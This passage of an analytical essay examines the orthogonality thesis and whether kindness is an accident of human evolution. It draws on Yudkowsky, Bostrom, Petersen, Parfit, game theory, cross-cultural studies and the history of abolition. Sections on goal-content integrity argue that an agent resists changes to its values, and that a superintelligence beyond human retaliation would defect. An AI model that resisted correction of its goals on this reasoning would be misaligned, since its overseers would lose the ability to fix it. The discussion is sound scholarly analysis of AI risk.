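The illustrator's defence is that advanced insects would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. Yudkowsky calls this a *fallacy-at-one-remove*, because the illustrator no longer assumes the insects have human tastes but still assumes they have human reasons for acquiring them. He warns that long arguments are especially risky because any step can introduce a human assumption. People who start from the conclusion and then look for a neutral-sounding argument for it will usually find one. Many biologists did this before the 1960s, when they expected natural selection to produce kind outcomes and thought up elaborate reasons why it would.

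The monster illustrates a bad reason for expecting other minds to share our tastes, but they might share some of them anyway. Bostrom (2012) quotes the passage in *The Superintelligent Will* and points out that an evolved alien could well care about food, air, injury, predators and its young. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders. He thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these, and that its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

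### Correct heaps and correct nests

Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct. Nobody remembers how they came to care, though the narrator wonders whether it began with an accident of sexual selection a million years earlier. The Pebblesorters have not worked out that a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, but readers can. Heaps of 7 and 13 are therefore correct, unlike heaps of 8 and 9. A heap of 1,957 is easily mistaken for a correct one, but 1,957 is 19 times 103.

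The story depicts human morality as an outsider would see it. The Pebblesorters have real disputes, and one side can be right. They can make progress, as people who came to reject slavery believe they did. But a visitor who understood everything about sorting pebbles might still not want to do it.

One reader objected that the story supports the opposite conclusion. A superintelligent machine would see that the Pebblesorters meant prime numbers even if they didn't see it themselves, so a machine programmed to make "correct" heaps would never make one of 8. Another reader replied that the objector could also tell that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether he would now devote his life to sorting pebbles. If he wouldn't, this reader asked, how could the Pebblesorters be sure that their machine wouldn't be like him? The objector has a point about machines that somebody has successfully aimed at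 correctness, but he hasn't shown that understanding correctness would make a machine aim at it.

The birds in *Orthogonality* also care passionately about something similar, having a prime number of stones in the nest. One of them, Boy-bird, fears that if aliens don't share this passion, the birds' nests are merely arbitrary. Girl-bird disagrees. She says that "Thirteen is correct" is true, and that an alien who ignores the number of stones isn't denying it, because the alien isn't asking the question. She compares this to humour. An alien could learn to calculate correctly which remarks the birds will find funny without being amused itself.

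Boy-bird's best argument is that aliens who can travel between the stars would surely care enough to put the right number of stones in every nest, since doing so would take only a tiny fraction of their wealth. But this works only if they care at least a little about correct nests. A billionaire who is slightly fond of opera may well pay for an opera house because he has so much money left over, but one with no interest in opera won't, however rich he becomes, unless it gets him something else. Girl-bird says that correct nests aren't among the aliens' priorities at all. If the aliens did want to give themselves new goals, they would choose ones that already appealed to them.

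The dialogue explains clearly how a mind could understand a value without sharing it. It is much weaker as evidence that most aliens would lack a sense of humour, because Girl-bird only asserts this. She has no more evidence for her view that love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species.

### The murder pill

Minds do change their values, and a cleverer mind might have more ways to do so. But Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. He might be delighted afterwards that he took it, but he has to decide beforehand, when the prospect of enjoying murder horrifies him. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) use Gandhi as the example instead, and add that the agent must be able to foresee correctly what the change would do.

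The same reasoning applies to harmless goals. Suppose the Baker, at high capability, is offered a pill that would give it the Doctor's utility function. It predicts that it will make a giant cheesecake if it refuses and a medicine if it accepts. It can only compare these outcomes using its current utility function, which scores the cheesecake 10 and the medicine 1, so it refuses. The Doctor would refuse the Baker's utility function for the same reason, since it would be giving up an outcome worth 10 for one worth −1. Neither agent values staying the same for its own sake.

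This holds for any pair of utility functions. An agent that swaps U for some other function V will end up with choice(c, V), which is one of the outcomes in F(c). But choice(c, U) is by definition the outcome in F(c) with the highest U. Therefore, for every V,

U(choice(c, U)) ≥ U(choice(c, V))

So the agent can't gain from the swap by its present standards. The proof assumes that the swap leaves the agent's options F(c) unchanged, and that the agent cares which values it has only because they affect what it will do. Both assumptions can fail. Bostrom calls the tendency to protect one's final goals *goal-content integrity*, and describes several exceptions. An agent might get better deals if others could see that it had come to value promise-keeping for its own sake. Other agents might reward it for having goals they like. It might save memory by deleting a part of its utility function that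 it would almost never need. It might also want to become compassionate, which would make changing its values one of its goals.

Erratio, a user of the forum LessWrong, asks whether Gandhi should take the pill if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. Suppose Gandhi cares only about the number of deaths, and expects ten if he refuses. If he takes the pill, he will kill the researcher and then, with his scruples gone, two other people. Three deaths are better than ten, so he should take it. If he also objected to doing the killing himself, he might still refuse. Either way, he judges the pill by the values he has before taking it. The argument therefore implies only that a far-sighted agent won't change its values on purpose unless its present values favour the change.

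People often don't resist changes to their values. They make friends or move abroad knowing that they will come to care about different things, and don't seem worried. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what their values are. An AI might not know exactly what its values are either, and then the argument would give it much less reason to resist change.

### Possible minds and likely minds

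Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. (Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so you can move along one without moving along the other.) By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

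The thesis fits well with the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Knowing that there is cheesecake in the fridge gets you out of your chair only if you want some. If Hume was right, a mind could learn every fact about what is good and still need a desire before it acted on them.

Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be possible to build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

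Arbital argues for the thesis by imagining an alien who pays people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them. *Orthogonality* adds that for any mind that could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes for pay, there could be another in which the same calculations directly control its actions. This argument supports the thesis better than merely being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip-maker does. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else, and we wouldn't expect to meet one.

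Arbital also describes a strong form of the thesis, in which creating an agent with a strange goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. This is plausible for paperclips, but less clear for one LessWrong commenter's suggested goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number.

Both forms are about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build, and the invented cases support only the claim about possibility. Yudkowsky could have given the Pebblesorters any passion he liked, so their passion is no evidence of how common such passions are.

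*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that clever minds could have terrible goals, and then proceeding as if intelligence and goals had almost no relationship in practice. Some readers do seem to confuse the two claims. When a forum user ran a poll asking what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one, though this is a small, self-selected sample. Bostrom himself says that the thesis doesn't make an agent's goals unpredictable, since we might infer them from its designers' intentions or, if it was copied from a human brain, from that brain.

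The modest claim still matters because, if it is true, we can't assume that an AI will be kind just because it is intelligent, and anyone who predicts kindness has to explain what would make it kind.

### Which goals would survive competition?

One way to argue about which minds are likely is to ask which would outlast the others. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that wastes effort on useless paperclips will eventually lose to rivals that don't. On this view, giving an AI an initial goal is like balancing a pencil on its point. It may stay up for a while, but any small disturbance will knock it over for good.

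*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which started a long argument on LessWrong in 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it denies that we should expect a mind that keeps improving itself to keep a trivial goal left over from its training. To do so, the mind would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursued power and intelligence directly. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that self-preservation and the pursuit of resources and ability are more than means to other goals. On this view, competition turns them into goals in their own right, and minds eventually converge on intelligence itself as a goal.

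Even a small use of resources can matter over a long time. Suppose that two equal populations of machines would double every year if they reinvested everything, but one spends 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips each year. After a century it is 37 per cent of its rival's size (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). After a thousand years it is about one 23,000th. But a patient paperclip-maker would make no paperclips until it had won, and would grow as fast as its rival until then. The essay concedes that such a machine could do science and collect resources "for now". So its argument depends on how much keeping the goal would slow the machine's growth, not on how much making paperclips would. The essay doesn't estimate this, and a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would also have to keep track of what "intelligence" meant as its ideas changed.

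The essay admits that its opponents have a strong reply. A machine might need to win only once, because a single AI that had defeated all its rivals could then keep any goal it liked. The essay answers that holding on to that much power would be hard and would keep rewarding intelligence. That may be true, but an AI that wants only to make paperclips can be as intelligent as the task requires.

Other readers doubted that competition favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, and ants do very well with little of it. Machines just clever enough to copy themselves and eat everything might win a race across the galaxy. A defender replied that thinking also brings in resources, since the species that thinks the most on Earth controls most of them. Thinking does both, and which effect matters more depends on the environment.

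The essay also calls it contradictory that a mind could conquer the world and never notice that its goal was an accident of training. One commenter replied that the mind would notice and not care. He knew that evolution had given him his values by accident, and he still held them. This seems right, since people who read about superstimuli don't lose their taste for cheesecake.

One defender of the orthogonality thesis complained that the essay attacked a view nobody held, since of course competition makes some goals more likely than others. If so, the two sides disagree less than they thought. Competition could well make some goals more common, perhaps including intelligence or power. Those would be convergent values, but they would not reassure anyone hoping for human values, as the essay itself says.

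### A mind that has to learn what it wants

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) plays devil's advocate against Bostrom and argues that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows.

He begins by arguing that goals are hard to write down. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, though it couldn't hold ordinary paper? Does a clip count if nobody is left with paper to clip? If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less frightening. Programmers can't answer every such question beforehand, so a machine with a goal of any real complexity will have to learn what its goal is.

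That leads to a puzzle, which Petersen calls *Hume's dilemma*. Learning means getting closer to some standard. If a machine revises its final goal to meet a deeper standard, the deeper standard was its final goal all along. If it has no such standard, the revision is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, we think he has improved, not just changed what he wants.

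Petersen's solution relies on coherence. A mind can start with vague goals and adjust them, along with its beliefs, until they all fit together. Coherence can guide this process but is too formal to be a goal itself. A machine that learned its goals this way would be reasoning about them, and Petersen thinks ethics can enter through that reasoning.

Some Kantian philosophers think that coherence is enough to make an agent ethical. Petersen doesn't rely on this view because, as Allan Gibbard has pointed out, a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible seems conceivable. Petersen argues instead that a superintelligence would have certain beliefs that together with coherence would make it ethical.

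Petersen starts from a man imagined by Derek Parfit who has *future Tuesday indifference*. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone does, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anybody. The philosopher Sharon Street calls her version of this person Hortense, and works out how she would have to live. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Her Tuesday self will remember the plan, which makes it even harder to carry out. Petersen concludes that an agent has to treat its later selves as partners if its plans are to be coherent. He then argues that a superintelligence would see no sharp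 line between its own goals and other agents' goals. When it brought its own goals into harmony, it would therefore include everyone else's, which is close to what many people mean by ethics.

Petersen's argument about learning goals is fairly convincing. It doesn't apply to goals simple enough to program directly, and a machine might learn a goal that its makers didn't intend, but Petersen is right that "the machine wants paperclips" leaves out how much is involved in learning such a goal. The last step is much weaker. The Baker cooperates with its later self because that later self will want cheesecakes too. If it expected to wake up tomorrow with the Doctor's values, it would try to prevent this, as the pill argument shows, rather than start giving those values equal weight. Blurring the distinction between itself and others wouldn't change that, because it might still treat everybody,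 itself included, according to how much cheesecake they were likely to produce.

### Parfit's hope and Street's eccentrics

Parfit himself used the man who ignores Tuesdays to show that a final goal can be irrational even when it rests on no false belief. The man knows that agony on a Tuesday will be real, that he will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational in this sense and still be excellent at planning, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

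Parfit believed in moral truths, and disagreement between thoughtful people troubled him. In *On What Matters* (2011), he hoped that people would come to have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If they would not, he thought it would be hard to keep claiming that anyone can recognise moral truths.

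Street defends the opposite view in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On her view, an agent's reasons for acting depend on the values it starts with, which could have been different, so a coherent Caligula would not be overlooking anything. She thinks such eccentrics seem obviously irrational only because we imagine them in too little detail. Once we fill in Hortense's life, she looks less like one person with a crazy preference than like two people sharing a body and at war with each other.

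*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that a change of basic preferences at midnight complicates the case, and proposes another reading of Parfit's example. Parfit meant the man in his example to be a single agent with a strange preference. If the man is instead two agents with fairly ordinary preferences, the case no longer tests whether a strange preference can be irrational.

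Much also depends on what Parfit counts as a distorting influence. If having Caligula's values is itself proof of distorted thinking, then everyone who meets the conditions will agree, but only because Parfit has excluded those who don't. If the distortions are things like bias, fatigue and self-interest, the claim is a real prediction, and a coherent Caligula would be a counterexample, though so far he is only conceivable. Parfit could be right about humans, who start with a lot in common, but wrong about Pebblesorters.

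### Knowing what is good and caring about it

One essayist who believes in moral realism uses Parfit's man to argue against the orthogonality thesis. A fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and the essayist argues that a mind millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. To be dangerous, such a mind would need to be good at reasoning in general, including about ethics. Since it would grasp facts about mathematics and logic that nobody can observe, the essayist sees no reason it couldn't grasp moral facts too. Humans, on this view, came to think about morality even though evolution shaped them to have offspring.

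The essayist gives moral realism about an 85 per cent chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis close to 50 per cent. If the thesis fails only when realism is true, the essayist must think the rest of the argument against the thesis has about a 59 per cent chance of working (0.5 divided by 0.85), which makes it more doubtful than realism.

A machine would first have to find the moral truths. A philosopher who replied to the essay compared the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a perfectly coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker along the threads towards a centre, but nothing marks which centre is the true one. A mind that starts in the wrong part of the web may therefore reach a false centre without any mistake in logic. The essayist answered that reasoning can also reveal new truths that coherence alone would not. If so, the comparison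 with mathematics is stronger, but an example that doesn't depend on human intuitions about what is obvious would be better.

Even if the machine found the truths, it would still have to be moved by them. Parfit's example is awkward for the essayist because the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays already knows everything about pain and days of the week that might have changed his mind. To say that a more intelligent man would care is to assume that intelligence includes responding to good reasons as well as planning well, and Bostrom's definition leaves out responding to good reasons.

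Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some pull against doing it. If they are right, a machine that sincerely made moral judgements would have some moral motivation, though it might want other things more. But a machine might never make such judgements. The maker of titanium cubes described in *Orthogonality* could get top marks in a written ethics exam by predicting which answers the examiners thought were right. It would go on making cubes whether we say that it knows the moral truth and doesn't care, or that it doesn't really know the moral truth.

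The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that the gap between knowing and caring is as wide in practice as this suggests. He complains that anyone who takes the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide can't regard education as a way of making people better. He grants that a paperclip-making AI might master all of moral philosophy and never apply it to its own goal, but he denies that this is obvious.

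Education probably makes some people better, but that is evidence only about people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that telling a human "you are valuing the wrong things" can work, sometimes in ways the person never expected. They think it works because the speaker and the listener already share many views about which values are worth having. A teacher who shows a pupil that his joke hurt somebody relies on the pupil not wanting to hurt people.

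## Whether kindness is an accident of human history

Few people would mind learning that their liking for sugar is an accident. They might mind more if the same were true of kindness, because people who value it usually think that anybody who doesn't is missing something. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin considered how differently a sense of right and wrong might have turned out. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill their brothers and queens do kill their daughters. Darwin thought that natural selection had produced the hatred behind these killings, like parental love, because it served the community.

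The bee example qualifies a bolder claim of Darwin's, which suggests that conscience is not an accident of human history. He thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. He reasoned that desires such as hunger are strong but brief, and hard to recall once satisfied, whereas the wish for company and the good of one's fellows is always present. An animal with a good memory will therefore feel dissatisfied when it remembers giving in to a brief desire at the expense of the lasting one. Language then allows the group to tell each member what it expects, and habit strengthens the result. A sufficiently intelligent bee would go through the same process, and would presumably feel guilty if laziness had kept her from killing her brother.

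Darwin expected a conscience to evolve independently in different species, but he thought that which acts felt right or wrong would depend on each species' history. He compared conscience to the sense of beauty, which various animals seem to have to some degree, though they admire very different things.

The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would surely look for a milder way to control the population. His reply expresses the hope that reflection leads different minds to similar values. Darwin, in a later edition of *Descent of Man*, answered that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bee's method would be any milder. Other societies gave up infanticide, which supports Sidgwick, but they may have done so because they already felt something for infants, and a bee might have no such feeling for her brothers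 to reflect on.

Another critic, Frances Cobbe, feared that human virtue would end if people generally accepted Darwin's theory. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue was so weak. He has a point, because people don't usually lose their conscience when they learn where it came from.

### From wincing to goodwill

*Human Values Are Contingent* gives a more detailed account of how humans came to be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares offer "one guess" about why a person winces when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Our ancestors lived among rivals and changeable allies, and it helped them to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but our ancestors could use their own similar brains as templates by pretending to know and want what another person knew and wanted. This pretence was not fully separate from their own feelings, so imagining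 another's pain hurt a little.

They call it a "decent guess" that evolution then reused the same machinery to let these apes think about themselves. They add that the real story is probably more complicated and may have begun long before the primates, which would fit with the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love to human mating patterns. In humans, these feelings and the love of family blurred together into a general goodwill. The feelings seem to them to be shortcuts that evolved because our ancestors needed to cooperate before they were clever enough to work out when cooperation would benefit them.

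A species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might have evolved instincts that track relatedness exactly. Its members would care strongly about a sister, who shares half their genes, and much less about a cousin, who shares an eighth. They might make alliances with everyone else by explicit agreement, without ever feeling any warmth towards them. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an old idea from science fiction, that aliens as closely related as the members of an ant colony would not need a general sense of fellowship. They are speculating in both cases and say they aren't sure how often aliens would be kind.

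The last part is cultural, and here they are more confident. They think it would be "ahistorical to deny" that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that all have equal standing before him, helped to end slavery. They suggest more cautiously that this belief may have spread because it went together with sending missionaries abroad. They would like to think that humanity could have reached the same ideal without the religion, but they don't think history happened that way.

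Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the story is oversimplified, but they are much less hesitant about its conclusion that human ideals are contingent. A chain of guesses can't support that much confidence. It shows one way kindness could have been an accident, but it doesn't rule out that most intelligent social animals would develop kindness in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the human way is surely not the only one.

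In an older version of the empathy account, Adam Smith and Alexander Bain argued that the sight of someone suffering revives memories of our own suffering, which we then want to relieve. Darwin asked why, in that case, we feel so much more for people we love than for people we don't care about, since a stranger's pain ought to revive the same memories. The template account has the same problem, because a stranger's brain is about as similar to mine as a friend's is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people sometimes switch empathy off, but don't explain what makes them do it.

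Darwin thought that sympathy may have started as Smith supposed, and that natural selection then directed it towards companions, because communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish and raise the most offspring. If he was right, other social species would be under similar pressure. Sympathy for companions would then be less of an accident than that origin alone suggests, though sympathy for strangers looks more accidental.

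### When cooperation pays

Game theorists use the *prisoner's dilemma* to study how much of this self-interest could produce without any sympathy. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choices are in the left-hand column.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
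| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose that they may meet again. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

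R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives

R ≥ T(1−δ) + δP

and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, so cooperating does at least as well as defecting if the chance of meeting again is at least one half. At one half, both score 6 in total. At 0.8, cooperating scores 15 and defecting 9, while at 0.2, cooperating scores 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

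A more forgiving player might use *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if δ is at least two-thirds, because below that a partner can profit by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

This derivation doesn't require the players to be primates or to have feelings. They could be people, aliens, or the Baker and the Doctor from the cheesecake model, with the Baker's payoffs counted in cheesecake and the Doctor's in medicine. Any minds that meet repeatedly, remember each other and want things the other can provide could have a reason to cooperate, so cooperative behaviour is a good candidate for convergence. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, however, because if each player expects the other always to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, however high δ is.

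The Baker can cooperate without caring about the Doctor. It values cooperation only instrumentally, as a way to get more cheesecake, and will stop when defecting would get it more. It therefore defects if it knows that this round is the last, or if the Doctor is too weak to punish it, whereas a kind agent would go on helping in both cases. If the punishment for defection is milder, so that P is 2 instead of 1, the chance of meeting again needed to sustain cooperation rises from one half to two-thirds. When P reaches 3, it rises to 1. If the Doctor can't retaliate at all, the Baker can take 5 every round, so it won't settle for 3 however likely they are to meet again. A superintelligence might be in this position with respect to humans.

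Evolution can still turn a useful strategy into something an animal wants for its own sake, as it did with the hummingbird's taste for sugar. People may likewise have evolved to like their friends because alliances were useful, and the liking continues even when a friend is dying and can never return a favour. Repeated dilemmas could therefore lead to kindness in many species. This is much less clear for a species clever enough to calculate the payoffs, since it could get the benefits of kindness without the feeling.

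### What sixty societies praise

If morality grows out of problems of cooperation, people everywhere should approve of the behaviour that solves them. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this prediction for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting property. They give returning favours as their example of a solution to the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

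The researchers used an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, randomly sampled from six regions of the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. The team found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two team members read them all and judged whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Agreement was only moderate at first, and the three discussed their differences until they settled them all.

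This produced 962 judgements, 961 of them positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. In seven other paragraphs about them, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

Approval of respecting property turned up in 90 per cent of the societies, helping relatives in 78, helping the group in 73, returning favours and injuries in 72, respecting superiors in 58, bravery in 53, and dividing disputed goods in 15. Where no approval was found, the society didn't necessarily disapprove. Approval of more of the seven behaviours tended to appear where the archive had more paragraphs on a society, so many of the missing cases are probably due to incomplete records.

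The near-perfect score is a little less impressive than it looks, because a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. But the readers also looked for disapproval and found no society that considered any of the seven behaviours bad.

Kindness to people in general was not one of the seven. The examples of helping relatives include avenging a relative's death, and the examples of helping one's group include going to war and favouring its members over others. Darwin's bees would largely meet these standards. The third reader also marked 148 passages praising generosity and sharing that the two authors did not count as fairness, but these often didn't make clear whether people were sharing with their relatives, their friends or anybody at all. The study is therefore good evidence that people everywhere value cooperation, but very little evidence about whether they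 value kindness to outsiders.

In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked why people treat cooperation as a duty instead of merely liking it, as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no idea of right and wrong, so he concluded that the need to cooperate can't be the whole explanation. Darwin's account of an animal that looks back on its past with regret is one attempt to explain the rest. Bloom also suspects, based only on intuition, that people in any community would condemn someone who walked up to a stranger and punched him. That would be closer to a universal concern for others.

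### Sharing with someone you will never meet

People don't always do what they praise. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The main experiment was the *ultimatum game*. One player receives a sum of money, usually worth a day or two's wages, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players want only money, the second will accept any amount, and the first, knowing this, will offer as little as possible.

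The players did not know who their partners were and played only once, so they could not reward or punish anyone in a later round. Students in industrialised countries usually offer between 40 and 45 per cent, and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half. *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports fuller results for 564 pairs of players. Some of those results appear here beside what the researchers knew of daily life in these societies.

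| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Daily life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little sharing outside the family |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat, often reluctantly |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | Accepting a large gift puts one in debt |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their catch for the camp to share |

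The Gnau and their neighbours the Au turned down offers above half nearly as often as low ones, which makes sense in societies where an unexpected gift creates an obligation. The Lamalera of Indonesia made the highest offers, averaging 57 per cent. They hunt whales from large canoes with crews of a dozen or more, so they need rules for dividing a catch.

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gained from working together outside the family and by how much they relied on markets. These rankings explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers, while a player's sex, age and relative wealth explained almost nothing. The figure is based on fewer than twenty averages, and the researchers made the rankings themselves. But it fits the idea that people learn to share where sharing benefits them, and then keep doing so in a game where it doesn't.

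The first player may make a generous offer out of fear of refusal rather than kindness. The team's calculations suggest that most groups offered more than they needed to, but a player who was pessimistic about refusals might have offered as much. The *dictator game* removes this fear because the second player must take whatever the first one gives. In the three societies that played it, Henrich and colleagues found average gifts of 20 per cent among the Hadza, 31 among the Orma of Kenya and 32 among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Students most often give nothing, but few or none of these players did. This is better evidence that people share without expecting a return, although the players may have cared what the researchers thought of them.

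All the people in such studies belong to one species, so whatever they agree on may come from shared ancestry, as with the emotions found in every known culture. Curry and colleagues chose their sample partly to avoid counting related cultures twice, but no choice of human societies can remove the shared biology. Studying sixty more societies would not show whether other intelligent species would also praise loyalty and returning favours. Differences between societies are more informative. The Machiguenga and the Lamalera are biologically very similar but share very different amounts, so biology alone doesn't determine how much people share.

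Hummingbirds and songbirds evolved a taste for sugar separately. The closest parallel for kindness may be the reports Darwin collected in *The Descent of Man* of crows feeding blind companions, and of an old, completely blind pelican that was so fat that others must have been feeding it. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for some 300 million years, so real sympathy in crows would be considerable evidence that kindness is not an accident of human history. But these reports are anecdotes, mostly second-hand, and Darwin also noted that some animals gore a wounded member of the herd to death.

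### Could slavery have lasted?

In the late 1780s a small group of activists in London began campaigning against the trade in enslaved Africans. Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and its navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades. If abolition would have happened eventually without them, human societies may tend to develop concern for strangers, but if it depended on a few people or an unusual moment, that concern looks more fragile.

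The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for the view that kindness is more fragile. The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* explains that he values a change by multiplying its significance, its persistence and its contingency, which depends on whether and when it would have happened anyway. If slavery would have ended ten years later without the activists, they achieved ten years of freedom for everyone it would have held, but they achieved vastly more if it would have lasted for centuries. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as saying that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

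The best-known argument on the other side is economic. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) recounts the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Research in the 1970s disproved his claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. His claim about free-market ideas held up longer, and historians still argue over how much abolition owed to changes in society as a whole.

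MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy observes that MacAskill stresses the activists' choices, while Brown stresses the moment in which they made them. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that the American Revolution made the antislavery movement possible. Before it, hardly anyone with power in the British Empire wanted to discuss slavery, since everyone but the enslaved benefited. Once Britain and the colonists fell out, each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery, and it became a political question.

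Brown thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, despite industry and machines. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, reports that he rejects all the arguments that growing wealth and education were bound to end it. People sometimes take him to claim more than he does. He says that abolition was not inevitable, but he doesn't call it unlikely or "highly contingent". He suspects that if Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the movement's most important figure in England, had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. He also warns that counterfactuals are tricky, and nobody can check what would have happened in the eighteenth century without the American Revolution.

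Whether kindness is an accident depends partly on whether chance produced the value itself or the decision to act on it. Brown says that just about every moral and religious tradition has described slavery as against nature in one way or another. Many eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that meat involves cruelty to animals and eat it anyway. On this account, the revolution and the campaign gave people reasons and ways to act on an aversion to cruelty they already had.

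This counts against the claim that Christian universalism was needed. The Quakers, who were central to the movement, believed that everyone had access to an inner light from God. But Quakers had owned slaves from the moment they arrived in America, so the belief was clearly not enough to turn them against slavery. Brown also says that none of the abolitionists thought freed slaves should be fully equal, though universalism seems to require it. Christianity certainly mattered to many of them, as *Human Values Are Contingent* holds, but it is harder to show that nothing else could have had the same effect. Brown also gives weight to the Enlightenment and to a new respect for strong feeling.

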